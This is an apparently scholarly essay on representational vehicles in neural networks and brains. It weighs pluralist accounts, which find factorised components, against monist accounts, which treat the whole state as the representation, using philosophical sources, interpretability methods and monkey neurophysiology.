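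Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, takes a much less generous view of the formats. He defines a format by the operations a system can perform on its representations and what those operations leave unchanged. For example, sorting makes sense for a list but not for a set, which has no order. He then asks which format fits a transformer's *residual stream*, the collection of vectors, one per token, that each layer reads and updates.

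In a transformer without a mask, where every token can attend to every other, shuffling the input vectors merely shuffles the output vectors in the same way. Klein compares this format to a bag of Scrabble tiles. Word order has to be added to each vector as extra information. Most text-generating models add a mask that stops earlier tokens from attending to later ones, which gives the positions an order but also prevents later words from revising the states of earlier words. The model's state at "fish" is therefore the same in "To fish, you need a rod", where the word is a verb, and "To fish, you are a giant", where it's a noun. Klein concludes that the format is at most *linear*, like a list, whereas human language processing needs something richer, such as a tree.

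He admits a gap in the argument, which is that a later position could hold a complete description of the sentence so far, though he sees no obvious way for transformers to do this. McCoy and colleagues moved "clever" from a sentence's subject to its object by editing a model's representation of the sentence, which suggests that these models can store at least some grammatical structure in their vectors.

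Klein's argument is about how the vectors are arranged across positions, and each vector could be factorised or joint inside. According to Sprevak and Fallon, he also makes a more general point that bears more directly on factorisation, which is that language models can represent complex structures although their own formats are simple. A state can represent something with parts without having corresponding parts itself, just as the number 2250 encodes a three-word sentence. A model's ability to report colour and shape separately therefore doesn't prove that its vehicle for a coloured shape has two components.

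### Separate components need separate uses

These accounts differ, but they all require something similar of a factorised code, which is that some process can respond to its individual features. Fodor and Pylyshyn require operations that respond to one constituent whatever accompanies it, such as the inference from "A and B" to "A", which works for any B. Van Gelder doesn't require the constituent to be present, but does require a general procedure for recovering it. Shea requires processing that suits each content, and Gärdenfors's separable dimensions are those that people can attend to one at a time. For Mallory, a dimension belongs to the format only if an operation is sensitive to it. On Klein's definition, colour and shape would be separate parts of a format if operations on one reliably left the other unchanged.

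Adding components at right angles isn't enough to satisfy this demand. Suppose a layer stores an object's size in one unit and its brightness in another, and later layers read only the sum of the two.

| Object | Size, brightness | What later layers receive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large and dim | (3, 1) | 4 |
| Small and bright | (1, 3) | 4 |
| Large and bright | (3, 3) | 6 |

Linear probes would recover both size and brightness perfectly. Raising the size by 1 would change the output by the same amount whatever the brightness, so the two would look like independent features even under intervention. But the rest of the network responds identically to the first two objects. On Shea's account the layer represents one thing, perhaps how conspicuous an object is, and in Mallory's terms the medium has two dimensions and the format has one.

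If a later step responds to size alone, to decide whether the object fits in a box, the network as a whole can distinguish all three objects, but it uses size and conspicuousness. To use size and *brightness*, it would also need a step that responds to brightness and ignores size. A factorised code for a given list of factors therefore needs, for each factor, at least one step that responds to it and ignores the others.

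Mante's monkeys come close to showing separate use of motion and colour. When the cue called for motion, their choices depended mainly on motion, with a small influence from colour, and the other cue had the reverse effect. The line-breaking mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the next word's length and the space left on the line in nearly perpendicular subspaces, but this is less clear evidence of separate use than it seems, because whether the word fits depends on a single combination of the two. Showing separate use would require a second task, such as one that depends on the word's length but not on the space left.

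### How many vehicles are there?

A pluralist, who holds that one state contains several representations, could use a sparse autoencoder's dictionary to identify their vehicles and count them. The state for a red circle might contain two (red and circle), or three if the dictionary also has an entry for red circles. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations differ in whether they have such entries, so the count depends on which one is used.

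Neuroscience has a version of this difficulty that doesn't depend on any one method. Mace, in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* (2025), starts from the idea that a vehicle is real if researchers can find it again at other times, in other brains and with other instruments. That requires a standard for when two patterns are the same. The standard might require the same neurons to fire, the same number of neurons, or neurons with similar connections, and it might compare the exact timing of each spike or only the average rate. In practice neuroscientists ignore some of the variation, as readers do when they recognise "cat" and "CAT" as one word. Mace accepts this as sound research practice but denies that it shows the vehicles are real, because it may lump distinct vehicles together or discard details that matter.

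Artificial networks remove part of the problem because researchers can record every activation exactly. But researchers still have to choose a standard of similarity, and studies that compare feature dictionaries by different standards report different amounts of agreement.

Mace draws on criteria that Shea proposed in 2007 for sorting the vehicles in artificial networks into types. A type should capture a property that the network uses to perform its task, and should abstract away from particular weights and activations. Different networks trained on the same task should be able to share a type, and the type should help explain why they succeed on new examples. The last criterion favours a factorised description where one is available. If a network classifies its first green star correctly because of what it learned from other green things and other stars, a list of whole combinations does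 not explain that success.

Identifying vehicles by their content also risks circularity. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies criticise the philosopher Frances Egan's view that vehicles are real and content is only a convenient gloss that scientists add. They reply that scientists find vehicles by looking for activity that correlates with some content they already have in mind, then revise both together. Work on neural networks is often similar. A probe for red is trained using labels for red. Autoencoders don't need labels, but people usually decide what an entry represents, and whether it is worth studying, by looking at the inputs that activate it.

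### One population, two contents

Hacohen and Vishne use Mante's experiment to argue that the contents themselves depend partly on researchers. They illustrate the puzzle with two neurons that respond to two properties, *X* and *Y*:

$$n_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}X + \tfrac{1}{2}Y, \qquad n_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}X - \tfrac{1}{2}Y$$

*X* is the sum of the two neurons' activities and *Y* is the difference, so both properties can be read from the pair, but neither can be read from one neuron alone. Hacohen and Vishne conclude that the whole population is one vehicle with two contents.

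They find this puzzling because they think that representation is exclusive, like legal marriage. Someone can be legally married to two people only relative to the laws of two countries. Likewise, they argue, one population can represent both colour and motion only relative to two different things, such as two biological functions. Nature supplies both functions at once and never singles out either. Researchers can attend to one at a time, so their interests help to determine what the population represents. (Hacohen and Vishne limit this conclusion to the representations that neuroscientists describe, and leave open whether thoughts have content of their own.)

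The argument depends on treating the whole population as the vehicle for each content. If *X* is 3 and *Y* is 1, the neurons' activities are 2 and 1. If *Y* rises to 3, the activities become 3 and 0, but their sum is still 3. The sum is a physical property of the population that tracks *X* and does not vary with *Y*, so it could be a vehicle with just one content. The sum and the difference depend on the same neurons but are distinct properties, just as a rectangle's area and perimeter are distinct though both depend on the same sides. Hacohen and Vishne themselves point out that perpendicular directions allow the population to misrepresent one property while representing the other correctly.

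Relativity also does not seem to imply subjectivity. A town can be north of one city and south of another without anyone choosing which city to consider. If a population represents colour relative to one use and motion relative to another, both facts can hold at once, regardless of who observes it.

Some of the disagreement about how many representations a state contains comes from counting different things. Hacohen and Vishne find one vehicle with two contents, Shea finds one vehicle with two meaningful dimensions, and someone else might call each dimension a vehicle. People who use these different descriptions can still agree about every activation and every effect of changing one.

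### Letting use settle the count

Dictionaries that disagree can't always be reconciled so easily, because they may divide the same state along different directions. Williams and colleagues question whether there is a single correct division. Biologists describe organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the true one, and researchers might choose one decomposition of a network for controlling its outputs and another for understanding how it generalises. On this view, having several dictionaries is not a problem, but a state no longer contains a definite set of representations.

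A pluralist can defend a stronger position by counting representations according to how later processing uses them. Shea accepts that which internal properties count as vehicles depends partly on the task, and that a single vehicle for one task may divide into many for another. But once the network and the task are fixed, the differences that later processing responds to don't depend on anyone's interests.

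Suppose two dictionaries use different axes for the plane that represents weekdays. If every later step uses only the angle, the choice of axes doesn't affect the processing, and the plane is one component that the dictionaries describe in different coordinates. If some later step uses one axis and ignores the other, the dictionary with that axis describes the network better. Similarly, an extra entry for red circles is only shorthand for the sum of the red and circle entries, unless some later step responds to red circles in a way that its separate responses to red and to circle don't predict.

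This standard also lets researchers predict errors, which a merely convenient description would not. If colour and shape are separate components, corrupting the colour component should cause mistakes in the steps that depend on colour but not in those that depend only on shape. Researchers could compare rival decompositions by how well they predict which answers go wrong.

However, the way later processing uses a state may not divide it neatly into vehicles. Many attention heads and thousands of neurons can read from the same layer of a language model, each along its own direction, and they may ignore a property only approximately, as the monkeys did. The philosopher Daniel Burnston denies that neural populations divide into vehicles in the way Shea's account needs. Where later readings cluster around a few directions or subspaces, a pluralist can count the clusters as separate vehicles and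 treat borderline cases as vague. If the readings were spread evenly over every direction, no division would fit the processing better than any other, so there would be no reason to say the state contained several vehicles instead of one.

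## Philosophical accounts on which the whole state is the representation

A pluralist needs a way to divide a state to count several representations in it. A *monist* account, as the term is used here, takes the vehicle to be the complete state, either a point in a single space or a path through it. The people grouped under this label describe their positions in other terms. Critics called the philosopher Paul Churchland's view "state-space semantics". Van Gelder wrote about superposed representations. Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience* (2021), defends what he calls a kind of "vehicle realism". They all doubt that one group of units carries one content while its neighbours carry another.

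### Meaning as position

Churchland proposed in 1989 that a network's concepts are positions in its activation space, and that the closer two concepts lie, the more similar their meanings are. He later illustrated this with a space in which each face is a point and faces that look alike are close together. His drawing had three dimensions, but he guessed that people use at least twenty. NETtalk, a 1987 network that converted English spelling into speech sounds, gives the idea some support. Its makers trained it only to produce individual sounds, but when they grouped the states of its hidden layer by distance, vowels separated from consonants.

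Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, object that a position in a space means something only if the space's dimensions do. If a dimension stood for the weight of a face's owner instead of the width of the nose, distances in the space would no longer predict which faces look alike. So something has to make the dimension stand for nose width. It can't be a position in some further space, since the same question would arise about that space's dimensions. If it is a causal connection between the dimension and noses, then a causal connection between "dog" and dogs could explain the meaning of "dog" directly, without the space.

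They also ask how two people could share a concept if their representational spaces have different dimensions. Suppose one person's space has dimensions for hardness, colour and weight, and another's has these plus a fourth for how animate things are. The second person thinks rocks are livelier than turtles. Rocks have the same position on the three shared dimensions in both spaces, but it would be odd to say that the two people have the same concept of a rock.

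### Comparing networks by their distances

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed comparing networks by the distances between their states, ignoring the individual dimensions. They present the same stimuli to two networks, measure the distance between every pair of states in each, and correlate the two sets of distances. With 627 stimuli, each network has 196,251 distances. Shifting, rotating or reflecting a space doesn't change its distances, and rescaling it uniformly doesn't change the correlation. The two networks don't need the same number of units.

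They tested the method on small networks that sorted measurements of light from coloured samples into five colours. Five networks with the same input encoding but different starting weights had hidden-layer correlations above 0.87. Networks with three different encodings still had correlations above 0.8. Two of those encodings were already nearly identical by this measure, so the agreement between their networks isn't surprising. The third had a correlation of only about 0.6 with the others at the input, so its agreement in the hidden layer is more impressive. But all the networks had to sort the samples into the same five groups, and that alone would push their states towards a similar arrangement.

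Churchland welcomed the method as an answer to Fodor and Lepore, who replied that he had confused a neural space, whose dimensions are neurons, with a semantic space, whose dimensions are properties such as hardness. They argued that matching states between brains with different numbers of neurons would not show that the matched states mean the same thing.

Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, thinks this reply misses Churchland's later position. The reply assumes that each unit's axis has its own meaning, which Churchland stopped claiming in 1998. From then on he held that a point gets its content from its position relative to other meaningful points and from its causal relations to things in the environment. The causal relations are essential because distances alone can't determine which concept is which. Three concepts at the corners of an equilateral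 triangle, for example, keep the same distances however we swap their labels. Laakso and Cottrell avoid the problem by labelling each state with the stimulus that produced it, which is already a relation to the world.

Shea treats clusters of nearby states as the vehicles of content. He holds that when two networks have learned to give the same outputs for the same samples, matching distances between their clusters are good evidence that the clusters have the same contents. Matching distances aren't necessary for having the same contents, since two networks could have clusters for the same properties but arrange them differently. Calvo Garzón (2003), in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, denies that the method can answer the worry about people whose other beliefs differ. That worry is about minds with different histories, but the colour networks all learned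 from the same samples.

### What distances reveal about factors

An account based on distances might seem unable to recognise separate factors, since it treats each state as a single point. In fact the distances contain a good deal of information about them. Suppose a state is the sum of a colour component and a shape component, and changes in one are at right angles to changes in the other. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distances add:

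$$\lVert h_{c,s} - h_{c',s'} \rVert^2 = \lVert u_c - u_{c'} \rVert^2 + \lVert v_s - v_{s'} \rVert^2$$

Two of the codes for sixteen coloured shapes show the difference this makes.

| Two objects differ in | Squared distance, 8-unit code | Squared distance, 16-unit code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour only | 2 | 2 |
| Shape only | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 4 | 2 |

Squared distances add up in the factorised code but not in the joint one. If the components add but aren't at right angles, the rule holds only on average. In the earlier example of the leaning parallelogram, where both stars had moved two steps to the right, changing colour alone gives a squared distance of 9 and changing shape alone gives 8. The squared lengths of the diagonals should both be 17, but they are 29 and 5, which average 17.

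The distances between all pairs of points fix their arrangement except for shifts, rotations and reflections, so a monist who accepts only distances can still describe everything geometric about a factorised code. Neuroscientists often study brains in these terms, under the name "representational geometry" (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013). According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, the distances also capture what any linear readout could extract, if the researcher first rescales the data so that noise is equal in all directions.

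But they don't show what the network does extract. In the earlier example, a layer stored size and brightness in separate units, but later layers read only their sum. The distances within that layer would be the same if later layers read the two separately. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) accept that calling something a representation implies that later neurons use the information, and that testing this requires changing the activity and observing the effect on behaviour. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues attribute some contradictory comparisons between brains and artificial networks to a similar problem, in which researchers inferred a shared mechanism from similar geometry.

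### Two meanings of superposition

In 1991 van Gelder surveyed what people meant by "distributed" representation and argued that the central idea was *superposition*, in which the same units or weights represent several things at once. In interpretability, "superposition" instead means representing more features than there are dimensions.

A representation can be superposed in van Gelder's sense without being superposed in the interpretability sense. In the rotated two-unit code for red and circle, both units help represent both properties, but the two features fit in two dimensions without interfering. A layer with more features than dimensions must share some units between features, but it needn't share all of them. Four features stored as two opposed pairs, with one unit for each pair, are in superposition in the interpretability sense, although no unit carries more than two of them.

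In the rotated code, red has its own direction, and a readout can respond to that direction alone. So van Gelder's kind of superposition isn't enough to establish monism, although it makes monism attractive by leaving no unit or group of units that we could single out as the vehicle for red.

### Sixteen propositions in one set of weights

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that some networks contain nothing that could be identified as a belief, because their weights store information in superposition. Their first network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", until its output was near 1 for the true ones and near 0 for the false ones. A second network learned the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks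 differed throughout, and no separate part of the second network held the extra proposition.

Ramsey and colleagues targeted an assumption of everyday psychology that they called *propositional modularity*. As *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* summarises it, beliefs are "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states that play a causal role". Suppose Alice wants to answer her email and to talk to her assistant, and believes she can do either at the office. We normally assume that there is a fact about which belief made her go, even though either could have. In the networks, all the weights contribute to every answer, so Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether one stored proposition rather than another caused a given output. They also argued that different networks can store "Dogs have fur" without sharing any feature that a psychologist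 could identify as that belief. If human memory works like this, they said, there are no beliefs in the ordinary sense.

As a much smaller example of the first point, suppose a network computes its output as a weighted sum of three inputs, using the smallest weights that give the right answers.

| Question, as inputs | Right answer | Output after storing the first two: weights (⅔, ⅓, −⅓) | Output after storing all three: weights (1, 0, 0) |
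| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | ⅓ | 1 |

Storing the third answer changed every weight, but the change is a single vector, (⅓, −⅓, ⅓), which can be added or subtracted without affecting the first two answers. So an item can involve every weight in a network and still be separable from the other items. Its direction depends on what else the network has stored, since learning the same answers in a different order would give it a different vector. A network with hidden layers, like the ones Ramsey and colleagues trained, isn't guaranteed to separate items even this much.

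### Looking for beliefs in activations

One reply is that everyday talk about beliefs implies nothing about how people store them. Another is that networks can have features in common at a higher level than the weights. Shea argues that networks with different weights can have matching clusters, and that these tend to stand for familiar properties, such as being a vowel. This answers the claim that such networks have nothing in common, but it doesn't show that single beliefs are separately active, because a cluster for vowels isn't a belief about anything in particular.

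Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes *occurrent* attitudes, which are active at a given time, from *dispositional* ones, which can be activated. Your belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional while you are asleep. In a network, he suggests, activations encode occurrent attitudes and weights encode dispositional ones. Ramsey and colleagues had considered identifying beliefs with patterns of activation, and objected that beliefs last much longer than activations. But the question about Alice concerns what was active when she set off. Her thought about email could be a distinct component of her state at that moment, even if her long-term memory has no distinct part for it.

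Chalmers responds only briefly to the 1990 argument, saying that a system can have beliefs and goals without an architecture built around them. His main concern is how researchers could find these attitudes in AI systems, ideally by keeping a running log of them. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because "kill" and "humans" are both active in "Kill humans" and in "Don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition isn't enough either, because a system might believe that a disaster has happened or have the goal of making one happen. Even a perfectly factorised code for concepts could therefore leave a system's beliefs and goals unidentified.

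He also describes an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022) that bears on whether a network stores facts separately. They found a middle layer of the language model GPT-J that mattered for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and adjusted it so that the model produced "Rome" instead. The edited model also produced advice to fly to Rome for people who wanted to see the tower. This suggests that a stored fact can be changed without retraining the whole network. But a prompt about a tower in Rome failed to produce the Eiffel Tower, so the researchers had altered something narrower than a belief about where the tower is.

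### Neurons that respond to several things

Burnston uses recordings of monkeys' brains to argue that the whole state is the vehicle of representation. He rejects a view he calls *algorithmic homuncularism*, which he finds in Shea's later account. On this view, distinct physical parts carry distinct contents, and the causal steps from part to part match the steps of an algorithm. Burnston objects that many neurons respond to several variables at once, a property called *mixed selectivity*, so researchers can't assign one content to one cell or group of cells.

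Burnston's first case is the standard model of choice, in which some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, represent the value of each option, and other cells then compute the value of the option chosen. Hunt and colleagues (2015) recorded from monkeys choosing between options with different rewards and costs. One component of the population's electrical activity tracked how quickly that activity built up during a trial, which was faster when the values were high. Once the researchers allowed for this component, the value of the chosen option explained nothing further about the responses of single cells. Burnston concludes that the chosen-value signal is a by-product of the whole population moving towards a decision. However, the values of the individual options still helped explain single-cell responses after the same correction, so the result removes only one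 supposed stage of the standard model.

He also cites a study by Rich and Wallis (2016), in which monkeys chose between two pictures they had learned to associate with rewards. The neural population's state switched back and forth between the values of the two pictures. It switched more often when the values were close, and decisions with more switches took longer. This fits the idea that the representation is a path through a single space, but it fits less well with Burnston's claim that contents don't divide up over time, because the same cells seem to represent one value and then the other.

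The second case is Mante's experiment, in which a cue signalled whether monkeys should judge colour or motion. Mante and colleagues also trained an artificial recurrent network on the task and disturbed it with brief pulses of colour or motion input. The network's state moved along a line with one choice at each end. In colour trials, a motion pulse pushed the state off the line, but it then returned to where it had been. A colour pulse moved it to a new place on the line, closer to one of the choices. In motion trials the effects were reversed, because the cue had put the network on a different line.

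Shea's later account counts colour and motion as two dimensions of one vehicle, and the cue as another vehicle. Burnston finds this arbitrary, because colour and motion could instead be counted as two vehicles, or all three variables as dimensions of one. The cells' responses don't single out any of these divisions, since nearly all the cells respond to several variables. Timing doesn't either, because every state of the population has a position on the colour, motion and context axes, so one content is never present without the others.

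### Axes as vehicles

A natural reply is that the axes themselves are the vehicles. A population's position on the colour axis could be a vehicle for colour, just as the sum of two neurons' activities could be a vehicle for one property in Hacohen and Vishne's example.

Burnston accepts something very close to this. He holds that a system has distinct vehicles for several contents if changes in each content affect how the system's state develops in distinct ways, and if those effects help the system perform its task. He says explicitly that the vehicles can involve exactly the same cells. By this test, Mante's population has separate vehicles for colour, motion and context. So his argument counts strongly against dividing a state by cells, but not against dividing it by directions, which is what a factorised code requires.

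The published axes are weaker evidence for such a code than they look, because the right angles between them come partly from the method. Burnston explains in a footnote that Mante and colleagues estimated a direction for each variable and then adjusted the directions to be exactly perpendicular. The pulses are better evidence that colour and motion have separate effects, but Mante and colleagues applied them to the artificial network, not to the monkeys.

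Mixed selectivity also comes in two kinds, with opposite implications for factorisation. If neurons respond to different weighted sums of red and circle, the code is still a sum of a red component and a circle component, as in the rotated two-unit code. Adding a neuron that fires only for red circles makes the code non-additive, because that neuron's response isn't a sum of separate responses to red and to circle.

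The extra neuron lets a linear readout select objects that have exactly one of the two properties, which is impossible with units for red and circle alone. Weights of 1, 1 and −2 on the red, circle and extra units give a total of 1 for a red star or a green circle and 0 for a red circle or a green star. *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) describes this benefit more generally. Nonlinear mixing produces high-dimensional representations, from which linear classifiers can flexibly extract many things. Finding that neurons respond to several variables therefore doesn't show whether a code is factorised or joint, because that also depends on how each neuron's responses to those variables combine.

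### When the count makes a difference

A monist could accept all this and still insist that there is only one vehicle. The point (4, 3) is both a single position in a plane and a list of two numbers. If the first number stands for colour and the second for shape, we can say that one state represents a green star, or that two components represent green and star. Both descriptions fit the same activations and distances. Having coordinates doesn't favour the pluralist either, because every state has them, including the states of a joint code.

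Pohl, Barack and colleagues (2026) separate several claims that neuroscientists make when they say that a neural response represents a feature. The response may be sensitive to the feature, specific to it, or invariant to other features. It may also be functional, meaning that the rest of the brain uses it. Researchers can test the first three claims by comparing stimuli with responses. Only the functional claim could settle how many representational vehicles there are.

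Suppose two networks have learned from every object in the earlier rectangle of coloured shapes except the green star. The first reads colour from the first coordinate and shape from the second, with boundaries halfway between the values. The second compares the whole state with the three it has stored and gives the label of the nearest.

| Object | State | Separate readouts | Nearest stored state |
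| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red circle | (1, 1) | Red, circle | Red circle |
| Red star | (1, 3) | Red, star | Red star |
| Green circle | (4, 1) | Green, circle | Green circle |
| Green star | (4, 3) | Green, star | Green circle |

Both networks have the same geometry and give the same outputs for every object they were trained on. But the second network classifies the green star as a green circle, because that is the closest state it has stored. The same difference appears if an experimenter starts with a red star, which is familiar to both networks, and gradually raises the first coordinate. The first network's output changes in colour but never in shape, while the second's switches from "red star" to "green circle" once the coordinate passes about 3.2. In this example, the pluralist description predicts the first network's behaviour, and the monist description predicts the second's.

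If the second network also stores the green star, the two networks give the same answers at every point in the plane, so no change to this layer can distinguish them. An experimenter could still distinguish them by damaging the processing after this layer. Disabling the readout for green in the first network would cause mistakes about all green objects, while deleting the stored green star from the second would cause mistakes only about green stars. If two networks matched on this test and every other test of how they use the state, the remaining disagreement would be about how to apply the word "vehicle".

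There may be no single answer for a whole layer of a real network. For example, rescaling a state to a fixed length depends on the size of the whole state, even if colour and shape are neatly separated within it. A later readout may then respond to colour alone. The monist description would suit the rescaling, and the pluralist description would suit the readout.
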